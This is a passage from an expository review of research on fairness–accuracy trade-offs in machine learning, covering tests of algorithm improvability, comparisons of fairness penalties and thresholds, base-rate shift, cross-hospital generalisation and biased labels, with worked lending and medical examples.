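The intervals come from the single model's own accuracy and disparity on the same data, so its results in the last row were bound to fall inside them. That row is therefore not evidence that the model is the best. The 2 percent for separately trained networks is more informative, because it means that 40 ordinary runs seldom did clearly worse than the single model. The third column shows that other methods almost never landed below the intervals, as they often would have if the single model had been poor.

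The order of the other methods is less certain. The shares for the reductions algorithm and the log-sigmoid surrogate each have an uncertainty of 10 percentage points, so the difference between 21 and 33 percent could be due to chance. The main table also does not account for sampling error in the competing results. Taufiq and colleagues repeated the analysis with that error included and got similar results.

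A method that produces many suboptimal points can also produce the best classifier at the accuracy a bank needs. An engineer who runs adversarial training 40 times can discard the bad results, as long as the good ones cover the useful part of the front. The 45 percent figure is stronger evidence that adversarial training is unreliable from run to run than that its best results are poor.

### Testing whether an algorithm can be improved

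Often an algorithm is already in use, and a regulator wants to know whether a fairer one would predict just as well. Economists have developed statistical tests for this. The answer can matter in court, where an unequal practice may be unlawful if such an alternative is available. The tests build on the fairness–accuracy frontier in *Algorithm Design* (*Journal of Political Economy*, May 2026).

The frontier compares algorithms on the error in group A, the error in group B, and the difference between the two errors. One algorithm dominates another only if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. An algorithm that raises overall accuracy by increasing the error in a small group therefore cannot dominate the original, as it could on a front based on overall accuracy.

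The frontier can include an algorithm that is worse for both groups than another available algorithm. Suppose the most accurate algorithm for group A has error rates of 0.10 in A and 0.30 in B, and the most accurate one for group B has error rates of 0.14 in A and 0.22 in B. Group B has the higher error rate under both, so the inputs are what *Algorithm Design* calls group skewed. An algorithm with an error rate of 0.25 in both groups is less accurate for each group than the second algorithm, but it has no disparity, so it can be on the frontier. *Algorithm Design* proves that reducing accuracy for both groups to reduce disparity is justified only when the inputs are group skewed.

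Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, test whether an existing algorithm is dominated. Their starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is that no permitted algorithm improves on it. The analyst then does the following:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Train a candidate algorithm on the first half, with any suitable method.
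3. On the second half, test whether the candidate is more accurate for group A, more accurate for group B, and less unequal. Keep the largest of the three p-values, so that all three improvements have to be significant.
4. Repeat with several new splits and take the median p-value.
5. Conclude that the algorithm can be improved if the median is below half the usual threshold, so below 0.025 for a 5 percent test.

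Taking the median p-value over repeated splits protects against cherry-picking. The p-value from a single split depends on luck, and an analyst who wants to prove discrimination could secretly try several splits and report the one with the lowest p-value. If ten splits gave independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be 40 percent. Real splits overlap, so the chance is lower, but the analyst still has an incentive to cherry-pick. A low median is harder to get by luck because about half the splits must have low p-values. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median is harder to manipulate with enough splits, and that seven are enough at the 5 percent level if the results are independent.

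They applied the test to an algorithm that a US hospital used to select patients for extra care. The data covered 48,784 patients, 43,202 White and 5,582 Black. The hospital automatically enrolled the 3 percent with the highest risk scores, and the alternative algorithms had to respect the same limit. They measured accuracy in each group as the average number of active chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year, because the program was for the sickest people. Disparity was the difference between the two groups' averages.

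The candidates were random forests that predicted the number of illnesses. The table gives the range over seven splits:

| | Hospital's algorithm | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.32 to 6.88 | 7.44 to 7.86 |
| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.02 to 5.27 | 7.25 to 7.43 |
| Disparity | 1.19 to 1.61 | 0.09 to 0.43 |

The hospital's algorithm required Black patients to be sicker than White patients to be selected. The candidate algorithms selected sicker patients from both groups and nearly closed this gap. The median p-value was 0.0001, so the hospital's algorithm was clearly not on the frontier.

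Auerbach and colleagues then asked how large an improvement the data could support. They could confirm up to a 64 percent reduction in disparity with no loss of accuracy for either group. The average measured reduction was larger, about 82 percent, but part of that could be due to chance. They could also confirm accuracy gains of up to 9 percent without an increase in disparity.

The result depends on how accuracy is measured. When Auerbach and colleagues measured it by the health costs of enrolled patients instead of their illnesses, they found no significant improvement. The hospital's algorithm predicted costs, so it was hard to improve on by that measure. Much of the original disparity therefore came from the choice of target, and a front with cost on the accuracy axis would have made the hospital's algorithm look much more defensible.

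A failed test is also hard to interpret. An analyst can prove that an improvement exists by producing one, but a failure may mean that no better algorithm exists, that the sample is too small, or that the training method in step 2 wasn't good enough to find one. The same uncertainty affects the lower limit of Taufiq and colleagues.

### Estimating the frontier with missing outcomes

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) estimates the frontier of all possible algorithms that use the available inputs, which avoids the search for a candidate. Liu and Molinari had already built an estimator and tests for data with every outcome recorded. The new version also covers selective labels, meaning outcomes known only for some people. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

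The estimator works much like the derivation of group thresholds. The analyst picks a weight for each group's error and for the signed difference between the groups' errors. For each kind of applicant, the analyst then chooses the decision with the lower expected weighted loss, which depends only on estimated probabilities. Averaging the losses from these decisions gives one point on the boundary of what is achievable. Because algorithms may randomize, the set of achievable results is convex, so varying the weights can trace its whole boundary.

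Flexible machine-learning models estimate the probabilities, and a correction removes the leading effect of their errors. The analyst can then calculate a confidence set for the frontier and test whether an existing algorithm lies on it. However, Auerbach and colleagues point out that the original estimator could not handle restrictions such as the hospital's 3 percent enrollment limit, whereas their own test can.

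To deal with missing outcomes, Liu and colleagues first assume that approved and rejected applicants with the same features would repay at the same rate. If the bank approved one in four applicants with certain features, each approved applicant counts four times, to stand in for the three who were rejected. This works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A bank that always rejects people below a fixed score has no outcomes to reweight for them.

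They also consider what can be learned without that assumption when accuracy means correct classification and fairness means demographic parity. Each possible pattern of missing outcomes gives its own frontier. If the existing algorithm is off every one of these frontiers, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. As of October 2026, the software and the empirical applications were still in development.

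### The effect of limited data on each group

Even with the right weights, a model trained on limited data will miss the intended point on the frontier. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) analyze the size of this error for linear regression with one model shared by two groups. The designer weights group A's squared error by w and group B's by 1 − w. Varying w traces the frontier, provided each group's best model predicts at least as well for that group as for the other.

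Estimation always increases the weighted error, because the ideal model has the lowest weighted error by definition. But one group can still get better predictions than the designer intended, while the other suffers a larger loss. In simulations, the trained model tended to be closer to the middle of the frontier than the chosen weight implied, so a designer who strongly favored one group got a more even compromise than intended.

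Fallah and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for every weight at once, so a designer can look at the whole estimated frontier before choosing w. For a fixed number of features, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√(number of people in A) + 1/√(number of people in B).

With 10,000 people in group A and 100 in group B, this sum is 0.11. Adding 990,000 people to group A lowers it only to 0.101, whereas adding 300 to group B lowers it to 0.06. The formula is useful for planning data collection, but it leaves out a constant that depends on the population, so it does not give a margin of error for a particular front.

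The best way to divide a fixed sample between two groups depends on what the designer already knows. A designer who knows the distribution of features in each group, such as a bank with records of all applicants but few repayment outcomes, should sample more from the group with the larger weight, noisier outcomes or more widely spread features. With equal weights and equal noise, a group whose features have twice the standard deviation should supply twice as many people. If the designer has to learn the feature distributions from the same sample and the groups follow very different patterns, roughly equal numbers work better, even when one group has the larger weight. Fallah and colleagues find the same kinds of error in logistic regression, so the unequal effects on the two groups also matter for classifiers.

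## Whether fairness gains hold at every level of accuracy

Researchers who propose a fairness method usually report how much it reduced disparity compared with an ordinary classifier. A bank can't tell from that figure alone whether the method is better than the ones it already has. The new method may give less disparity at every level of accuracy the bank might want, or it may only reduce disparity by giving up accuracy, in a trade-off that older methods can match.

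Suppose the bank already uses a fairness penalty, and researchers propose two new methods, X and Y. The table gives the lowest disparity each method reaches at three levels of accuracy. The first row for the old penalty is the plain classifier, with λ = 0.

| Accuracy | Old penalty | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

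A paper on X could compare X's last row with the plain classifier and truthfully report that X cuts disparity by 75 percent. The bank would still gain nothing by switching to X, because its old penalty reaches the same point with a larger λ. A paper on Y could report only the first row, a cut of 30 percent, even though Y is better at every accuracy. Real methods often have less disparity than their rivals over one range of accuracies and more over another.

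*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures of the first kind. Its method estimates how each training example affects the loss in each group, then reduces the weight of examples that help one group at the other's expense. On seven datasets and four fairness measures, one version of the method cut disparity by more than half in 17 of 28 cases, and the other did so in 19. A limit on lost utility kept the method from simply giving up accuracy. But the baseline is a plain classifier, which any working fairness method should beat on disparity.

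### Penalties compared at the same accuracy

Liu and colleagues compared their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, which looks at the groups' whole score distributions, with four others on four tabular datasets and the CelebA photographs. One rival uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of how strongly predictions depend on the sensitive attribute. On Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the averages over ten splits were:

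| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.63 | 16.52 |
| Gap in mean scores | 82.42 | 1.29 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 81.90 | 2.47 |
| HSIC | 82.89 | 2.66 |
| Kamishima's penalty | 81.81 | 0.71 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.31 | 2.42 |

The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty dominates the two other kernel penalties here. The remaining two penalties have less disparity but lower accuracy than the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, so neither they nor it dominates. Adult, COMPAS and the census income data, each with gender and with race, make six settings and give 24 comparisons between the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty and an older one. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty dominates in 12, an older one dominates in one, and neither dominates in the other 11. Those 11 include all six comparisons with Kamishima's penalty.

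To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues varied each penalty's weight and plotted disparity against accuracy. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty had the lowest demographic parity gap at most accuracy levels, and its lead was larger at high accuracy. As accuracy rose, the gap under several older penalties began to climb abruptly, while the new penalty kept it low for longer:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the plain network (gender) | Abrupt rise, older penalties | Abrupt rise, Cauchy–Schwarz |
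|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6 | about 82.0 | 85.0 |
| COMPAS | 66.9 | about 63.0 | 65.5 |
| Census income | 82.0 | about 81.0 | 81.5 |

On Adult, a bank that needs 84 percent accuracy would therefore have good reason to prefer the new penalty. On the census income data, the new penalty leads by only half a point of accuracy. Its accuracy there had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across splits when gender was the sensitive attribute, so its lead is much less certain.

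Matched comparisons are least reliable near the top of the front, because disparity changes quickly there while accuracy barely changes. In the bank's threshold example, the first cuts in disparity lower accuracy by at most 0.06 per unit of gap removed. Removing 0.05 of the gap therefore lowers accuracy by at most 0.003, about as much as the plain network's accuracy on Adult varied between splits. Two identical methods could seem to differ by several points of disparity at the same measured accuracy only because one had an easier split.

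Liu and colleagues also report that a penalized model can be less fair than a plain one when training puts more emphasis on accuracy. On COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the model trained with the maximum mean discrepancy penalty had a fairness gap of over 14 points, compared with 13.22 for the plain network. The results table they cite lists a gap of 3.09 for the same penalty, so the larger figure presumably comes from the high-accuracy end of the penalty's trade-off curve. The plain network's gap had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence of harm, but it does suggest that the penalty had stopped helping at that level of accuracy.

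The evidence of harm is stronger when a penalty targets one measure and the bank cares about another. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, all four older penalties, including the one on mean scores, raised the equal opportunity gap, whereas the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty lowered it to 2.3 points. A method that does better at matched accuracy under demographic parity may therefore do worse under equal opportunity, so each measure needs its own comparison.

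### Benchmarks of many methods

Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so benchmarks that test many existing methods under the same conditions are useful. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, ran 45,079 experiments with seven penalty and adversarial methods on 14 tabular and image datasets, with a smaller test on text. They wanted a common setup partly because accuracies reported in earlier papers on the Adult dataset differed by up to 17 points. Differences in data preparation explain part of that gap, which is too large for results from separate papers to be compared at the same accuracy.

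HSIC had the best trade-off overall, mainly because of its results on tabular data. It did less well on images. For most methods, a larger weight reduced disparity, as expected. Adversarial debiasing was the exception, with results scattered over the plot and no clear trade-off. This agrees with the large share of suboptimal results that Taufiq and colleagues found for adversarial training.

The method that is best overall may not be best at every accuracy level on every dataset. Han and colleagues divided each result by the plain model's accuracy or disparity and then pooled the datasets, so a relative accuracy of 0.99 means a loss of 0.85 percentage points on Adult but 0.66 on a census task about travel times. The benchmark also predates the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, which dominated HSIC in four of the six settings in the averages above.

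Some popular datasets have almost no disparity to remove. On a census task about changes of address, the plain model's demographic parity gap for gender was 0.18 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Halving that gap would be a 50% reduction, but a change of 0.09 points would make no practical difference.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison, although it measures individual fairness, which asks whether similar people get similar predictions. It compares five strategies for finding Pareto-optimal models on 102 datasets, 51 subsamples from each of two census tasks. Average test accuracy was very similar for all five strategies, but disparity varied considerably, so the fairer strategies didn't get their advantage by giving up accuracy. Because the datasets cover only two prediction tasks, the result may not extend to other kinds of data.

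### One accurate model with different thresholds

The comparisons by Liu's and Han's groups left out group thresholds, which need only one trained model. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether more complicated methods could beat group thresholds. They trained 11,000 models for 11 evaluations on six datasets, each with between 49,000 and 2.3 million people. They measured fairness by equalized odds, taking the larger of the two gaps.

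Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons made two mistakes. The first was to compare threshold methods, which usually closed the gap completely, with methods that only narrowed it. If thresholds give 0.76 accuracy with no gap and a penalty gives 0.77 with a gap of 0.05, the penalty may be more accurate only because it left a larger gap. They therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best decisions for any permitted gap.

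The second mistake was to compare methods built on different underlying models. A fairness method with a better learning algorithm can look better even if its treatment of groups adds nothing. Cruz and Hardt correct for this by "unprocessing" each fair model, which means choosing the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, regardless of fairness. Suppose a plain classifier has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.20, while a fair network has 0.77 and 0.05. If unprocessing raises the network's accuracy to only 0.79, the plain classifier has the better scores, and thresholds on those scores should match or beat the network at a gap of 0.05. If unprocessing raises it to 0.82, the network has the better scores, and the bank should apply the thresholds to the network instead.

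For each dataset they did the following:

1. Train 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms, with randomly chosen settings. Four of the algorithms were ordinary ones, and the rest combined an ordinary one with a fairness method, such as the reductions algorithm.
2. Unprocess all 1,000 models on validation data and pick the most accurate.
3. For that one model, find the most accurate decisions with a gap of at most 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on.
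4. Compare the results with the 1,000 original models on separate test data.

On every dataset, the single adjusted model matched or dominated every other model at every level of disparity, within 95 percent confidence intervals. Because step 2 ignored fairness, this result means that the most accurate scores were also the best starting point for fair decisions. Wilms and Heitz found a similar result on Adult, where thresholds on a logistic regression beat a gradient-steering method.

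On three of the five main datasets, however, the most accurate model after unprocessing combined boosted trees with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may benefit from extra computing time, since the full reductions algorithm took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. An engineer who wants the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness should include these models among the candidates and choose by accuracy.

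The result covers only tabular data, where boosted trees probably give scores close to the true probabilities. Taufiq and colleagues, who also tested photographs and text, found many cases where adjusting a trained model's output gave suboptimal results. A bank that isn't allowed to use group membership in its decisions can't use this method, so the matched comparisons between penalties remain the relevant evidence for it.

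### How the cost varies between settings

Even the same adjustment can have very different costs. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's threshold method in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, health care, education and a benchmark collection. Two of the eight use the same law-school data, so there are seven independent sources. In one of those two, which predicts who will pass the bar exam, three models cut the demographic parity gap between racial groups by 96 to 97 percent:

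| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.014 | 0.159 |
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| Random forest | 0.336 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

These losses come partly from a change in thresholds, not only from enforcing parity. The plain models used the usual threshold of 0.5, whereas the adjusted ones used thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among people who pass and the accuracy among people who fail. Suppose 90 percent of candidates pass. Predicting a pass for everyone has an accuracy of 0.90 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.50. A rule that is right for 75 percent of those who pass and 75 percent of those who fail scores 0.75 on both measures. Switching from the first rule to the second lowers accuracy by 0.15 even without a parity requirement, about as much as two of the three models lost.

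The random forest's small loss of accuracy is hard to interpret for the same reason. Narla treats it as a counterexample to the idea that large fairness gains must greatly reduce accuracy. But a classifier that predicts a pass for nearly everyone would also have a tiny gap and, if most candidates pass, would lose little accuracy. The share of candidates the random forest predicted to pass would show whether that happened. A plain model with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy would separate the two losses, and Narla lists the lack of such a model as a limitation.

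The change of objective is easier to see in consumer lending. Boosted trees originally flagged people in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as people in the highest. The adjustment reduced that ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers flagged from under 4 percent overall to about 40 percent in every income group, twice the actual default rate. A lender would be unlikely to see the result as a fairer version of the same classifier.

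Better data can raise accuracy and fairness together. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied property taxes in the United States, using 26 million home sales. Assessors estimate what each home is worth, and owners pay tax on the estimate. At a tax rate of 1 percent, the owner of a $100,000 home assessed at $120,000 would pay 1.2 percent of its value, while the owner of a $500,000 home assessed at $450,000 would pay 0.9 percent. Fairness here means removing this pattern of higher effective tax rates on cheaper homes, so it differs from parity between demographic groups.

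Assessors who have little information about a home tend to estimate a value close to the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. More information can correct both errors. In a first experiment, Smith and colleagues trained two models for each county, one with three facts about each property and one with up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those, or 99.9 percent. That percentage excludes the other 1,151 counties, where at least one of the two measures did not change significantly.

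The second experiment started from counties' actual assessments and added public census data about the neighborhood. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of those counties, while in the other nine one improved and the other worsened.

More accuracy doesn't always make property assessments fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals mostly correct assessments that are too high, so they can improve accuracy while shifting the tax burden towards cheaper homes. Smith and colleagues also warn that a trade-off between accuracy and fairness may appear once an assessor's models are close to the best achievable.

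Neither experiment used a preference weight. The extra data moved the whole front, whereas changing λ only moves the model along it. A bank with a poor model may therefore benefit more from better data than from a larger λ, at least until the model improves.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programs that have to choose whom to help with limited resources. They found negligible trade-offs in every policy area they studied, whatever the size of the program, the period or the relative size of the groups. This can happen when many people have scores close to the cut-off, because a program can then change the balance between groups considerably with little loss of accuracy. For example, if a program with 500 places moves 20 of them from people with a 60 percent chance of needing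 help to people in another group with a 57 percent chance, it loses 0.6 expected correct choices out of 500.

### When a larger weight changes nothing

A sweep over weights may also produce no front. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied early-warning systems, which predict whether new students will complete their program so that advisers can contact those predicted not to. Colleges often buy these systems and cannot change the model inside. McConvey and colleagues therefore trained a stand-in model on records from a college in Ontario, treated it as fixed, and tested six ways of adjusting its output on 42,138 students.

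One of these, a simplified version of a method called GetFair, looks for a single threshold for all students that maximizes

λ × fairness + (1 − λ) × accuracy.

At λ = 0.3, the threshold fell from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46, depending on the attribute. This changed 1,189 predictions when the attribute was age and 942 when it was residency (domestic or international). At λ = 0.7 and λ = 1, which give fairness more weight, the predictions were the same as the original classifier's for both attributes.

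McConvey and colleagues attribute the lack of any response at high weights to the single threshold, which they say cannot equalize groups with different base rates. That explanation is incomplete. At λ = 1 accuracy no longer counts, and a threshold of 0 would remove the gap by predicting success for everyone, though such predictions would be useless to advisers. Lowering the threshold had also narrowed the residency gap in predicted success at λ = 0.3, from 0.160 to 0.122. The search, which makes random changes to the current threshold, therefore seems to have missed fairer options, so the lack of response reflects the search more than the front.

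For gender, they report a demographic parity gap of 0.628 to 0.634 at every weight. The test results in the same paper show a gap of 0.43 before the adjustment and 0.35 at λ = 0.3, so the nearly constant figures may come from other data. The test gap also depends on a group of just 42 students, who had no recorded gender or a gender other than male or female. Between women and men, the gap was 0.11 before the adjustment and 0.10 after.

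Other methods in the study changed many predictions without helping much. One set a separate threshold for each group so that about half of its students would be predicted to succeed. This brought the groups close to parity, but the share of successful women who were predicted to succeed fell from 97 to 59 percent, and advisers would have had to contact half of all students. Two other methods widened the residency gap from 0.16 to about 0.20 because they treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. The smaller group, international students, already had the higher rate of predicted success.

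Engineers can catch such failures by recording how many predictions each setting changes, along with the disparity it achieves. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) also recommends comparing achieved fairness and utility instead of λ, but the results can depend on how utility is measured. On FLCHAIN, a survival-prediction dataset, six values of the weight λ gave undominated models when utility meant ranking people correctly by risk, but only λ = 300 did when utility meant the accuracy of the predicted survival probabilities. A method that leads at every level of one utility measure may therefore lose that lead under another.

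### Where the gains are most reliable

A gain over the plain classifier is easier to establish than a gain over another fairness method. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) varied the fairness weight λ on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a survey of medical spending. Accuracy stayed fairly stable at small and moderate weights and dropped visibly at larger ones. In Liu's curves, all the penalties could achieve low disparity at some loss of accuracy. So an engineer working in the middle of the range can expect a real reduction in disparity from most penalties, and the choice between them matters less.

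The choice of penalty matters more near the plain model's accuracy, where Liu and colleagues saw the largest differences between penalties. Those differences are also the hardest to measure, and setting thresholds on one accurate model might remove them. Cruz and Hardt's results suggest this for equalized odds on large tabular datasets, but none of these studies directly compares the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty with thresholds.

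Whether the gap shrinks also depends on group size. Narla found that the threshold method reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2. Four of the five failures were on COMPAS and census income data, where the gap depended on groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set. The COMPAS test set, for example, had seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When such small groups were excluded, the gap shrank in 13 of the 14 cases. Excluding them makes the measurement more reliable, but it doesn't show that the method treats those groups well.

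Where the gap was already below 0.05, the method widened it in three of four cases, though only by 0.001, 0.011 and 0.022. A bank whose classifier is already that close to parity has little to gain from the method and should check that it doesn't widen the gap.

The amount of data affects the whole trade-off curve. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* reports that both accuracy and fairness can be more sensitive to λ when data are scarce. Liu and colleagues suggest that COMPAS was difficult because it has only 6,172 people. Cruz and Hardt's five main datasets each had at least 600,000, so a bank with a few thousand past loans may get less consistent results than they did.

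## Whether a point on the front holds up on new data, true labels and each group

A bank chooses a point on the front by measuring accuracy and disparity on past applicants, using the outcomes in its records. The point can turn out worse than it looked if later applicants differ from past ones, if the records are wrong, or if the gap between groups closed only because one group got worse decisions. These problems would remain even with a test set large enough to eliminate sampling error.

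### Base rates that change after training

Suppose the bank has reached demographic parity by using a lower threshold for group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.50 |

Then a large employer closes, and the base rate in group B falls to 0.20. If good and bad borrowers have the same features as before, the true and false positive rates stay the same, and so do the two equalized odds gaps of 0.05 and 0.15. But group B's selection rate falls to 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.45, which opens a gap of 0.05 between the groups' selection rates even though the bank changed nothing.

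Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that this holds in general. A group's selection rate changes by the change in its base rate times the difference between its true and false positive rates. That difference is 0.6 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so parity survives only if the two selection rates happen to change by the same amount, for example if the base rate falls by 5 points in group A and 6 points in group B. A classifier can keep parity under every change in base rates only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which makes it useless. Asiaee and Aryan also say that parity survives if both base rates change in the same proportion, but this doesn't follow from their theorem. If both fell by a tenth, the bank's selection rates would be 0.47 and 0.485.

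A change in the sizes of the groups affects overall accuracy but not the gaps, because each gap is a difference between rates within groups. The bank's accuracy is 0.80 in group A and 0.71 in group B, so overall accuracy is 0.755 with equal groups and 0.782 if group B shrinks to a fifth of applicants.

Equalized odds is stable only as long as the distribution of features stays the same among people with the same outcome and group. If the bank moves its applications online and good borrowers in group B start to report their income differently, their scores change, and so does the group's true positive rate.

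If only the base rates have changed, the bank can restore parity without waiting to see who repays. It knows that group B's selection rate is now 0.45, so the formula in the table gives a base rate of (0.45 − 0.35)/(0.85 − 0.35) = 0.20. Asiaee and Aryan estimate the new base rates from unlabeled data, correct the scores, and choose new group thresholds. For someone in group B with a score of 0.40, the odds of repayment were 0.67. The odds implied by the base rate have fallen from 0.43 to 0.25, so the corrected odds are 0.67 × 0.25/0.43, which correspond to a score of 0.28. On synthetic and partly synthetic data, their method restored parity with little loss of utility.

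Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested the theory on models whose internal features reveal as little as possible about a person's group. They trained the models on data with equal base rates, then tested them as the base rates moved apart. When training matched the groups' features overall, the demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. When training matched them only among people with the same label, the equalized odds gap stayed between 0.03 and 0.05, but the demographic parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. The researchers changed the base rates by deleting positive examples, so the features of the remaining people stayed the same by design, which seldom happens when base rates change in practice.

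### Moving a model to another hospital or state

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whole fronts from one hospital on data from others. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four sensitive attributes and six training methods. They measured disparity as the gap between groups in the rate of whichever error would leave a sick patient undiagnosed. They measured utility by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the finding higher than a random patient without it.

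The fairness methods worked well on the Boston data. An ordinary model's rate of missing an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, and some methods closed this gap at a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues then tested all the models on X-rays from five other collections, in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but disparity was much less predictable. The correlation between disparity in Boston and disparity elsewhere was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, positive but below 0.5 in three more, and as high as 0.98 among the rest. Models on the Boston front often weren't on the front for the other data.

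A gap can open when a model gets worse for everyone, but more so for one group. One model trained in California to recognize X-rays with no disease labeled almost the same share of sick women and sick men as healthy there. In Boston, that share was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also compared eight rules for choosing a model when only the first hospital's data are available. They applied the rules to models with a good AUROC, in 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose internal features were least predictive of the patient's group led, on average, to a smaller gap on new data than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the first hospital. The reported p-value for this comparison is about 10⁻⁹³, which is too small for a rank test on 42 combinations. It seems to come from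 comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples, in which case more resampling would make it smaller still. The average difference is better evidence, though it comes from X-rays alone.

Parikh and colleagues disagree that removing group information is a good general goal. They tried it on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks, after deleting half the positive examples in one group to enlarge the difference in base rates. The table shows two of the seven tasks:

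| Task | Training | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| | Features matched overall | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| | Features matched within each label | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-ray) | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| | Features matched overall | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | Features matched within each label | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

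On the census data, matching the features overall nearly removed one gap but made the other six times larger. Across the seven tasks, it increased the equalized odds gap in four and reduced it in three, including both X-ray tasks, so the results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes came from removing group information incompletely, which can reduce a model's unnecessary reliance on group membership. Matching the features within each label reduced the equalized odds gap in six of the seven tasks with a small loss of AUROC, so it is the safer choice when base rates differ.

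Reducing some of the disparity in a new hospital may not require a new model. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers in two hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, no classifier's AUROC differed statistically significantly between racial groups. Yet at the shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 points, and in 54 at the other, with a median of 6. The classifiers ranked patients about equally well in each group, but one group's scores were higher overall. This held for every network used to extract features from the images, even one with random parameters.

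They did not test a remedy, but the result suggests checking the group thresholds on local patients before retraining a model. It also suggests testing each hospital separately, because all the Hispanic patients in their test data came from one of the two hospitals. Pooling the two could have made a difference between hospitals look like a difference between ethnic groups.

Census data show the same contrast between places. *Retiring Adult* (2021), the paper that introduced the ACSIncome dataset, reports that a model with group thresholds set to achieve demographic parity between racial groups in one US state could have a substantial gap in other states. Time made less difference. A national model adjusted for parity on 2014 data still had parity in 2018, although its accuracy had fallen slightly. Base rates and features presumably changed less over those four years than they differ between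 states.

The same experiments compared one national model with a separate model for each state. After adjustment for parity, the state models were 80.2 percent accurate and the national model 79.2 percent, and the gap between groups was below one point for both. The state models were already 1.1 points more accurate before the adjustment, so their advantage came from fitting each state separately. Achieving parity lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

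### When the recorded labels are biased

So far, the recorded outcomes have been correct. Now suppose the bank records 10 percent of the good borrowers in group B as defaulters, perhaps because its staff forgive late payments more readily in group A. With 100 applicants in each group and 30 good borrowers in group B, three people have the wrong label. The bank's current classifier rejects all three. A fairer classifier makes the same decisions, except that it also approves these three and two other people in group B who will default.

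| | Current classifier | Fairer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the records | 0.82 | 0.795 |
| True accuracy | 0.805 | 0.81 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity gap according to the records | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| True equal opportunity gap | 0.20 | 0.10 |

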